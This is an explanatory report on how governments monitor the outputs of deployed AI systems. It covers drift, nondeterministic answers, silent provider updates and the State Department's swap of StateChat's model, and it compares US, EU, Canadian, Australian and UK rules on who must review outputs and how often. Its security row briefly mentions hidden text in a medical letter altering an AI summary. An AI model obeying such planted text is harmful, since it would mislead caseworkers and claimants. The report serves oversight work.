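# Monitoring the outputs of government AI systems after deployment: what a review plan must specify and who carries it out

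## What does it mean to monitor an AI system's outputs after launch?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to draft records, rank cases and inform decisions about people. Testing before launch can show whether a system works well enough to use, but someone has to keep checking that its results are still right after launch. This is called monitoring. A monitoring plan sets out what the agency will measure, how and how often, who will do it, and what will happen if a result is bad.

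Suppose a benefits agency buys a system to summarize the medical evidence in disability claims. The company that supplies the system is the provider, and the agency that uses it is the deployer. Each summary is an output. Scores, recommendations and draft letters would also be outputs. A use case is a system together with the purpose it is used for, so if the agency's press office drafts announcements with the same software, that is a second use case, with much smaller risks. The first use case may count as high-impact AI, a federal category for systems that strongly influence decisions about rights or safety, but the second would not. US federal agencies must list and publish their use cases at least once a year, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* (OMB is the White House's Office of Management and Budget).

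*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment monitoring as any measurement of a system after it enters at least partial working use. This includes measurements taken during a pilot in two field offices, as well as a count of server failures. Output review is the narrower task of judging whether particular outputs are acceptable, as when a physician compares fifty summaries with their source files.

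The physician needs to judge the output against the correct answer, called ground truth, which in government often arrives late or never. Anyone can open the file and see right away whether a summary left out a diagnosis. But the agency may find out whether it was right to deny the claim only on appeal, two years later, and if the claimant never appeals, it won't find out.

Suppose that at launch 4 in every 100 summaries omit something material, which is the baseline rate. The agency might then set a threshold, such as a rise to 7 in 100, at which it must pause the system. Staff need the baseline to tell whether a later rate of 6 in 100 is a deterioration, and the threshold determines when they must act. The usual reason for such a rise is drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or the world that makes outputs less reliable. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives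 the example of a model that learned from disability claims filed before the pandemic, which may do badly once claimants with long COVID begin to apply.

### Why testing before launch is not enough

A test before launch measures one version of a system on inputs the testers chose. After launch, the population can come to differ from those inputs, as it did with long COVID. The system can also give different results on unchanged inputs.

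Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, normally pick each word partly at random. An operator can suppress this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the answers can still vary. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the values of language models, cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how the server grouped requests into batches for processing. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 answers were identical.

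An AI system may reach different conclusions when it is given the same input more than once, which matters more than a change in wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirty-eight models answered sixty graduate economics problems, each in four versions, five times at temperature zero. The stability score was (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the final answer changed across the five runs. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.88, or roughly two changes of answer for every three sets of five runs. The problems were hard, and the models got about four in ten wrong even in the plainest version. Answers may well be steadier on routine paperwork, but an agency would have to run its own cases more than once to know.

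In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would rank the same households consistently. They used real vulnerability assessments of households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. They had two small open models judge which of two households was more vulnerable, combined each model's judgments into a full ranking, and then repeated the whole procedure. The correlation between a model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. These figures are a poor guide to current systems, because the models were far weaker than what an agency could buy in late 2026 and each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, which by itself makes rankings less stable. But the test costs little, and any agency that ranks people could copy it.

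People's behavior also changes after launch. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of tasks, and staff find uses for it that no tester tried. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted to know who was using a system, since the stakes are different for a tool that doctors rely on than for one that clerks use to tidy their prose. If a screening model seems to favor certain phrases, more applicants will use them.

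An agency that rents a model over the internet typically calls it by name, and the provider can change the model without changing the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice and found that the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A monitor needs a figure like this to tell an update from ordinary variation.

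*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a system's behavior without public disclosure. A provider can make one without altering the model itself, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany each request, adjusting a safety filter, or routing requests to a different model. All nine providers examined in the paper offered versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the safety documents.

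The models behind an AI system can change or disappear within a year. In September 2025, Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) tested four models by asking them to fund fictional startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of favoritism had shifted. For instance, the advantage it gave to graduates of elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The evidence for a shift in the overall pattern is fairly strong (p = 0.005 across nine effects together), though no single effect passed the strictest test. The study concerned venture capital rather than public benefits, but an agency that rents the same models is exposed to the same changes.

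Sometimes the government makes the change itself. In February 2026 President Trump ordered most agencies to immediately stop using the products of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The State Department then moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document reported in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the old one's, Defense One (2026) reported. The chatbot kept its name and its users, but an error rate measured with Claude would not be a reliable guide to the replacement's performance. Defense buyers in particular risk treating a swap like this as an ordinary software update and skipping the checks, according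 to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). StateChat may also have to change models again, since Facchini notes that OpenAI plans to shut down the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

### Four activities that share a name

Officials use "monitoring" or "review" for at least four activities, and each misses things that another would catch.

A caseworker who reads a summary before relying on it is checking an output before use. Of the four, this check is best placed to stop a bad output from reaching the person it concerns. The caseworker can catch errors that the case file contradicts, but only by opening the file and resisting automation bias, the common tendency to accept what a machine produces. The check will rarely reveal that summaries for one group of claimants are less detailed than for others, because each caseworker sees only a fraction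 of the cases. Unless someone records the corrections, the agency learns nothing about its error rate, even from thousands of checks.

Periodic review of a sample gives that rate. A reviewer might draw 200 of last quarter's 20,000 summaries, check them against the files and compare the result with the baseline. This can expose patterns that no single caseworker would notice. But it usually comes too late to help the people in the sample, and it does nothing for those outside it. A sample of 200 may also contain no examples of an error that occurs once in a thousand cases, and a fault that appears the day after one review can continue until the next.

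System statistics cover every output and can raise an alarm within hours. A program might track the share of claims that the system marks as weak, or how often staff overrule it. The choice of statistic matters because standard IT monitoring counts errors and response times, and *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in large organizations, points out that drift does not show up in either. A system that has drifted can give slightly wrong answers promptly and without an error message.

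Better statistics exist, even where ground truth is missing. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used one that dates from early work on human judges. If a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, its three judgments contradict one another. Count such triples, call the number T, and divide by the largest number possible for that many households. The coefficient of consistency is then

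ζ = 1 − T / T_max

so that 1 means no contradictions and 0 means as many as there could be. The researchers computed it for three small models on homelessness and emergency-room cases, and separately measured how far each model's ranking held steady from one run to the next. The Llama model contradicted itself least on all four datasets, but the Qwen model gave the steadiest rankings. An agency that tracked only one of the two figures could pick the wrong model with some confidence. Neither figure shows whether the ranking is fair, either. As Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, their measures cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. A model that always put young applicants last could score a perfect 1.

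An outside auditor has no stake in the system and can ask whether the agency carried out the reviews it planned, or whether it should be using the system at all. Project staff seldom ask themselves those questions. The weakness of an audit is that it goes out of date. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year, but a model can be retired within that time. The longest notice that any provider in Facchini's study promises before retiring a model is six months, and in the two cases that could be checked, the provider gave three months where its policy said six. Some findings do outlast the model. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen of Facchini's baseline runs, across five providers, but its size varied so widely that a regulator who relied on last year's figure would have had the wrong one.

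An agency that answers every question about monitoring with "a human reviews each output" has therefore described only the caseworker's check, and it may not know its error rate.

### What NIST found when it asked practitioners

In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied how people in the field monitor AI and what stops them. It held three online workshops in April and May, one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. (Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) It also conducted a literature review, which grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring, and the team coded excerpts from the papers the same way. The last column below applies the categories to the disability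 summaries.

| Category | NIST's question | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do summaries still include the important diagnoses? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Does it keep up on the busiest days? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Can caseworkers see where a statement came from? |
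| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can hidden text in a medical letter alter the summary? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to rules and directives? | Does the agency handle health data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do people with some conditions fare worse across the program? |

Output review falls mostly under functionality and human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of practitioners' comments in the workshops than of the research literature, and Rao and colleagues think the subject may be underexplored.

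Their main finding is that validated methods are scarce. Participants described a lack of standards to monitor against, good ground-truth data, and agreed baselines and thresholds. Some were unsure what to do after finding an anomaly. Medicine does not look much better, even though its regulation is comparatively strict. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The NIST evidence is softer. It consists of opinions from the spring of 2025, recorded in staff notes, and cannot show how many agencies monitor well or badly.

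The report shows that practitioners had not settled who should do the monitoring. One of its groups of open questions is headed "Who monitors?", and participants raised the matter several times, along with who could act on a finding and how monitoring differs from an audit. Participants included staff from OMB, which writes the federal rules on AI, and from the Departments of State, Justice and Homeland Security. The quotations are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which of the doubts came from these officials.

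Monitoring is difficult partly because several people share the job. The reviewer examines outputs under the plan. The accountable official accepts the risk of the use case and must answer for it, possibly without ever reading a summary. Each US federal agency also has a Chief AI Officer. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes this officer as responsible both for compliance with AI policy and for championing the agency's AI strategy. Those two duties can conflict. An inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, can audit and investigate all of them. The provider knows when the model has changed, but the agency has the files that would show whether the change did any harm.

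## What do governments' own rules require, and of whom?

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets most of the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, which it issues as memoranda. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and to follow seven minimum practices, including monitoring, for the riskiest uses. The memorandum replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025.

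A memorandum of this kind is an instruction within the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but under one of its footnotes it creates no rights for the public, which matters if an affected person goes to court. The European Union has instead passed a law, Canada and Australia have mandatory policies for their own departments, and the UK relies mainly on guidance. Australia comes closest to requiring a named person for monitoring, but that person can delegate the work.

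### Which systems US agencies must monitor

The monitoring duty applies only to high-impact AI. Vought defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights or privacy, access to programs and services, health and safety, or infrastructure and other sensitive assets.

This definition plainly excludes a spell-checker and includes a model that scores disability claims, if staff deny the claims with low scores. The medical summaries described earlier are harder to classify. Caseworkers are supposed to decide from the file and use the summary as an aid, but if most of them read only the summary, it has become the main basis of the decision. Monitoring could show how often caseworkers open the file, but the agency has to classify the system before monitoring begins. OMB does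 not define "principal", so an agency that wants to avoid the extra work has some room to decide that the definition does not apply.

Under OMB's rules, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having a caseworker sign the letter. But OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without its output being a principal basis for the agency's decision.

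OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen kinds of use, including decisions on benefits, fraud detection in government services, patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, the hiring and firing of federal employees, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An "appropriate agency official" can overcome the presumption by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision with its reasons. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make this determination, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and could not delegate it. Since 2025, the official who decides that the safeguards do not apply may work in the program seeking to use the system.

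The presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the listed areas, so an official who thinks a system does not meet that test could conclude that the presumption never applied and that there is no determination to write down or publish.

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, which other policies govern. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department must apply the practices to its high-impact AI outside national security systems, but it does not have to list its individual use cases, so outsiders have less information about them.

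### What the monitoring duty consists of

Section 4(b)(iii) of M-25-21 requires "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". The aim is to identify adverse impacts on the AI's performance and security, including any that may violate laws on privacy, civil rights or civil liberties. Agencies must then mitigate these impacts and keep proper documentation.

OMB sets no interval, so "periodic" could mean every month or every three years. It also does not explain whether "where feasible" applies to human review, to testing, or to both, or who decides what is feasible. To waive the duty formally, the Chief AI Officer must make a written determination, and the agency must publish a summary of it and renew it every year. An official who concludes that human review is not feasible does not have to follow this procedure, though the general duty to document how the agency has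 implemented the practices still applies.

The section requires agencies to review use cases, but it doesn't require them to sample outputs. A committee could meet once a year, discuss whether the summarizing system still suits the disability program, and record that it had reviewed the use case, all without reading a summary. Reading the section to allow this is probably too generous, since it is hard to identify a fall in performance without looking at what the system produces. Still, an agency that relied on the committee would not clearly be in breach.

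Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to the context of use or the data. That covers both drift and the unannounced model updates that Abraham and Bucknall described. OMB also tells agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but it lets them decide what that level is and does not ask for a baseline or a threshold. If two agencies each found material omissions in 7 of every 100 summaries, one could pause its system and the other could keep using its own, and both could claim to have followed the rule.

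The closest thing to a monitoring plan in M-25-21 is part of the impact assessment that an agency must complete before it deploys a high-impact system. The assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and a procedure for reassessment after a significant modification. OMB defines a significant modification as a change to the system, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A change of underlying model, like the one the State Department made to StateChat, could easily qualify in a high-impact system, but the agency would have to know about the change to follow the procedure.

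Other minimum practices produce information that a monitor could use. People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and successful appeals supply some of the missing ground truth. OMB does not tell agencies to use the results of appeals in monitoring, but it would be sensible to do so. Agencies must also give staff and the public a way to comment on a use case, and must use the comments in their decisions about the AI.

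OMB encourages agencies to monitor AI that is not high-impact but does not require it. It suggests that agencies test any AI they buy on an ongoing basis, including in real-world conditions, where practicable.

### The April 2026 deadline and the ways around it

Under M-25-21, agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. The agency, which benefits from the system, also judges whether it complies, and M-25-21 does not require anyone outside the agency to confirm that judgment. OMB can ask for the documentation directly, in periodic reviews or through the annual inventory, but the memo sets no penalty for noncompliance.

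Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people who interact with the AI opt in and out. OMB does not set a numerical threshold for "limited". A pilot of the disability summaries in two field offices might affect thousands of real claims over a year. NIST would count measurements taken during that pilot as post-deployment monitoring, but OMB's rules might not require the agency to take any.

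Waivers are harder to get. The Chief AI Officer must find that, for a specific application, complying would on balance increase the risks to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. An agency can waive even the monitoring requirement this way, but the waiver would appear in the public summary.

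### The people M-25-21 names, and the one it leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency follows every step of M-25-21 before it launches the disability summaries. Staff test the system and write the impact assessment. An independent reviewer, who works for the agency but took no part in developing the system, reads the assessment and notes any concerns or gaps. The official who will accept the risk receives those comments and signs. OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone who answers for the program's results.

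An agency's Chief AI Officer must set up the process for independent review, keep a central list of high-impact uses, oversee compliance, and establish processes to "measure, monitor, and evaluate" how the agency's high-impact AI performs. In the largest agencies, the post belongs to a senior executive, and the deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs a governance board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. OMB lets an agency give the job to someone who already holds another post, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

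If the summaries begin to omit more diagnoses six months after launch, M-25-21 does not identify who in the agency should notice. It assigns the duty to monitor to "agencies". The Chief AI Officer must ensure that a process exists, but that duty does not include carrying it out. The independent reviewer has read the assessment and has no stated duty to review it again, although a careful agency might ask the same person to do so when it updates the document. The official who signed accepted the risk on the evidence available at launch, and OMB does not require anyone to show that official later results. Caseworkers must be trained to interpret the output, but each sees only a few cases and may not notice the change.

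Agencies are free to fill this gap by naming a reviewer for each use case. A Chief AI Officer who takes the duty to establish monitoring processes seriously will probably do so, since a process with nobody assigned to it will achieve little. But an agency can also produce the impact assessment, the independent comments and the signature without naming a reviewer.

OMB may have had good reason to write the rule this way, since federal agencies range from the Department of Veterans Affairs to commissions with a few dozen staff, and no single job title would suit them all. M-25-21 also tells agencies to keep risk management proportionate and avoid unnecessary bureaucracy. But OMB could have required each agency to name someone of its own choosing, as it did for the acceptance of risk.

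### What the 2024 rules asked for

OMB memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), was more specific about what happens after launch. It required agencies to review each safety-impacting or rights-impacting system (the categories that high-impact AI replaced) at least once a year and after every significant modification. People had to carry out the review, which had to include retesting the system in a real-world context. An agency authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system also had to take part.

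M-25-21 has no equivalent of those three requirements. It replaces the annual minimum with "periodic" and "where feasible", sets no fixed date for renewed testing, and requires independent review before the agency accepts the risk but does not explicitly require repeating it. At the benefits agency, this means nobody from outside the program has to look at the summaries again once they are in use.

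M-25-21 also makes two smaller changes to M-24-10 that affect monitoring. M-24-10 required training to help staff combat automation bias, and M-25-21 keeps the training but no longer mentions automation bias. M-24-10 also required agencies to assess whether a rights-impacting system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. Under M-25-21, agencies are to look for impacts that may violate civil rights law. This is narrower, because a system could omit more diagnoses for one group than for another without anyone having established that this was unlawful.

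The older rule, M-24-10, required an annual review to determine whether the context, risks, benefits and agency needs had changed, but it did not require a sample of outputs of any particular size. It did not require a named reviewer either, because the independent "authority" that took part could be an office or a board. Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year available, and OMB replaced the memorandum four months after that date, before any agency had to complete an annual review under it. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether the annual review worked or was an empty burden.

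### Language models and M-26-04

In December 2025, OMB added rules for large language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04, requires the models that agencies buy to follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and it must not manipulate its responses in favor of ideological dogmas ("ideological neutrality").

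These rules apply to every language model an agency procures, including the many that are not high-impact. National security systems are again exempt. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the updated policies must include a process for staff to report outputs that violate either principle. The vendor must also offer a way to receive such feedback, though a general inbox is enough.

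This is the only one of the three memoranda with a rule about individual outputs, and the rule depends entirely on users noticing something wrong. A caseworker who finds an invented diagnosis in a summary could report it as a failure of truth-seeking, but an omitted diagnosis is much harder to spot because nothing on the page looks odd. The agency also cannot calculate an error rate from these reports, because they count the bad outputs people noticed but not the outputs they checked.

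M-26-04 relies on contract terms and does not require agencies to test a purchased model after they start using it. Agencies should make those terms material to payment so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) followed the same approach in a May letter, which describes the principles as ones that agencies must enforce when they procure language models. If an agency builds its own model, OMB expects it to document whether and how it carries out recurring evaluations. The agency could apparently meet that expectation by documenting that it does none. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

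### The European Union divides the work between provider and agency

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of each high-risk AI system to set up a monitoring system based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyze data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to establish whether it continues to meet the Act's requirements.

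This is an actual plan, which M-25-21 does not quite require. But the provider sees little of what happens in a benefits office. It may get data from the agency or from other sources, but its duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. A company that monitors a police system may therefore lack the most informative records.

Article 26 sets out the agency's duties as a deployer. The agency must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and support those people. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* also requires the agency to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must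 tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately.

So a European agency has to choose individual people who have authority as well as training, which is more than M-25-21 requires for monitoring. But these people are responsible for overseeing the system's use, and an agency could reasonably appoint the caseworkers who read each summary before relying on it. The agency itself must monitor the system as a whole, and the Act sets no interval for doing so. What this monitoring covers depends heavily on the provider's instructions, so an agency that receives sparse instructions may do little monitoring. The Act also lets agencies decide how to organize their staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies.

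The rule on records helps reviewers by requiring agencies to keep the logs that a system generates, so far as they control them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. If a claimant won an appeal two years after the denial, a log kept for only the minimum period would have been gone for eighteen months. A benefits agency could well conclude that an "appropriate" period has to outlast its appeals process, but it would have to decide that itself.

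Public authorities have an extra obligation to register. If an agency finds that a high-risk system is missing from the EU's database, it may not use the system. An agency can also become a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, according to the Act's definition as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. An agency that built its own summarizing system would then have the duties of both a deployer and a provider, and would have to write the monitoring plan.

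European agencies can make an argument similar to the American one about the principal basis. Even in a listed high-risk area, a system is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. A provider might say this of software that only summarizes evidence for a human decision. The provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and the authorities can ask to see it.

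### Which EU duties already apply

Most of these duties do not bind agencies yet. The AI Act was due to apply generally from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 8, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules include the Article 26 duties to assign oversight, monitor use and keep logs. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III to the Act, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

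Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so providers have formally owed a monitoring plan since August 2026. The duty has very little practical effect, though, because the EU did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements against which the provider is supposed to monitor.

If a system is already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply, it is covered only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must nevertheless comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits agency that launched its system in 2026 and left the design alone could therefore go almost four years without an enforceable duty under the Act to monitor it. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption applies to a system's type and model, so one unit lawfully on the market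 before the rules begin to apply is enough to exempt later units of the same unchanged design. An agency that bought the system in 2029 could therefore rely on another customer's purchase in 2027.

As of the Act's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, providers were also still waiting for a monitoring plan template. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The July amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. If the Commission publishes the guidance at the deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months before the main rules apply. The EU's lawmakers argue that a voluntary template lets providers fit monitoring to their own organization, but it will also make it harder for an agency choosing between two products to compare their plans.

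### Canada and Australia cast a wider net

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Because it includes systems that support decisions, this test is considerably broader than OMB's. It would almost certainly cover the disability summaries, even if every caseworker also read the file.

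The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that determines which safeguards apply, and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The department must review and update the assessment on a scheduled basis, including when the system's functionality or scope changes. The directive's 2021 text also required departments to develop processes to monitor the outcomes of their systems "on a scheduled basis", both to guard against unintended results and to check compliance with the law. A department must therefore have a schedule, but it can choose the interval.

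In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen senior-level accountability and enhance testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. One of the proposals that led to the change, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, was for the responsible assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. The department would submit the summary before the system went into production, so the senior official's approval, much like the American signature, could not reflect anything learned in use.

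Canada also allows an unusually wide range of people to review a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* permits peer review by experts from any level of government, university faculty, outside vendors, or researchers from civil society, including labor unions. By contrast, M-25-21 requires the independent reviewer to come from inside the agency.

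Australia has the clearest rule about naming who is responsible. The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025. It applies, with some exceptions, to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are broadly the departments and agencies of the national government. It introduced a requirement that each use case within its scope have an "accountable use case owner", and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* makes that owner responsible for regularly monitoring and evaluating the use case. Each entity must record the owner's name and email address in a register, which it sends every six months to the Digital Transformation Agency, the body that runs the policy.

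The policy's scope is again wide, covering any use case in which the AI will "materially influence" administrative decisions or is designed to use personal or sensitive data. Either criterion would cover the disability summaries. The Digital Transformation Agency explains in an appendix to the policy that early experiments are exempt only if they do not commit the agency running them to going ahead, risk harming anyone, or create or worsen privacy or security risks. A field-office pilot on real claims would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption, although it might well fall outside the American rules.

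A board or senior executive must also govern high-risk uses. The agency must review each use at least every 12 months and report to that board or executive, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. The register shows the dates of the last and next reviews, so the Digital Transformation Agency can see when one is overdue. This is close to the annual review that OMB abandoned, but it adds a name and a date that someone else can check.

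A system's owner may not be the person who reviews its outputs. Agencies can split the owner's role, for example between a business manager and a technology manager, and owners can delegate their tasks to other suitable staff. The register needs to show only the owner. If the owner of the disability system asked a junior analyst to check fifty summaries a quarter and the analyst stopped after the first quarter, nothing in the register would change until the next annual review, and then only if the system were rated high-risk. The register would still show an owner to ask about the lapse, but the public could not look up who that was, because the register is internal. Agencies instead publish a more general statement of how they use AI, which they must review at least once a year, according to the APS Academy, the Australian public service's training body.

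Rules organised by use case are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Australia lets agencies either treat a product such as Microsoft Copilot as one complex use case, with safeguards suited to its riskiest use, or register each use separately with its own owner. The first option is simpler, but it makes one person accountable for everything that thousands of staff do with the tool.

### The UK relies on guidance and publication

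The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and to have a robust process for testing and monitoring. It does not set a review interval or require a named reviewer. The UK has no equivalent of M-25-21 or Australia's register of owners.

The firmer British rule requires central government departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The template for these records, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has fields for the role of the senior responsible owner and how often the team reviews the tool after deployment. Whether a department wrote "annually" or "when needed", a journalist or a member of Parliament could ask whether the reviews had taken place. In the United States, an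 outsider can find a use case in the public inventory, but OMB's memoranda do not require agencies to publish a review schedule or monitoring results.

### The rules side by side

The table covers duties that apply after launch. For the EU, it describes the law as it will stand once the postponed rules take effect. Each EU member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

| Rule | Who must monitor | How often | Must a person be named? | What is published | What follows from a breach |
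|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-24-10 (replaced April 2025) | The agency, with an internal authority not involved in development or operation | At least yearly, and after significant modifications | No | Use case inventory | Agency must stop using the AI until it complies |
| US, M-25-21 | The agency, through processes the Chief AI Officer establishes | "Periodic", where feasible | Only the official who accepts the risk, who signs | Inventory, compliance plan, summaries of waivers and determinations | Agency must safely discontinue the use; no penalty |
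| US, M-26-04 (language models) | No one; staff can report bad outputs | No interval | No | No monitoring results | Possible end of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| EU, Article 72 | The provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | No | Nothing from the plan, which is in the technical documentation | Penalties under national law |
| EU, Article 26 | The agency as deployer | No interval | Agency must assign competent people to oversight, though not to output review | Registration in the EU database | Penalties under national law; separately, a duty to suspend a system that presents a risk |
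| Canada, directive | The department, under the responsible assistant deputy minister | On a schedule the department sets (2021 text) | No named output reviewer | Results of the impact assessment | Measures the Treasury Board can take under the Financial Administration Act |
| Australia, policy v2.0 | The accountable use case owner, who may delegate | "Regularly"; at least every 12 months if high-risk | Yes, the owner, by name and email address | A general transparency statement; the register of owners is internal | No penalty in the accountability standard |
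| UK, playbook and transparency standard | The department | No interval; the public record describes the review schedule | Role of the senior responsible owner | A record for each tool in scope | No penalty in either document |

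## What must a monitoring plan specify?

Most of these rules leave the contents of a monitoring plan to the agency. The closest thing to an official American list is in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (June 2021) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The framework sets out five monitoring practices and the questions an auditor should ask about each. It is a good start, but an agency could follow all five without anyone reading an output.

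### GAO's list and what it leaves open

GAO wants an agency to plan how often it will monitor a system, based on how the system is used. A system that detects phishing needs more frequent checks than one that recognizes objects in images, because phishers change their tactics and most objects keep looking the same. The agency should also document how much drift it will accept, what its monitoring finds, and how staff respond. It should regularly reconsider whether the system is still useful, and have measures that help it decide when to retire the system. Before it extends the system to a new region or purpose, it should work out the conditions under which that makes sense.

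GAO counted a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important. Its sources included 68 publications and a forum of 23 experts, so its list of key practices reflects what informed people agreed on in 2020. GAO did not test whether agencies that follow these practices catch more bad outputs.

Four years later, Harris (2025), who directs GAO's work on information technology and cybersecurity, restated the framework in *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to a House subcommittee about the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had reported 40 AI use cases in 2023 and 229 in 2024. The testimony mentions five monitoring practices but describes only two, planning and ongoing assessment.

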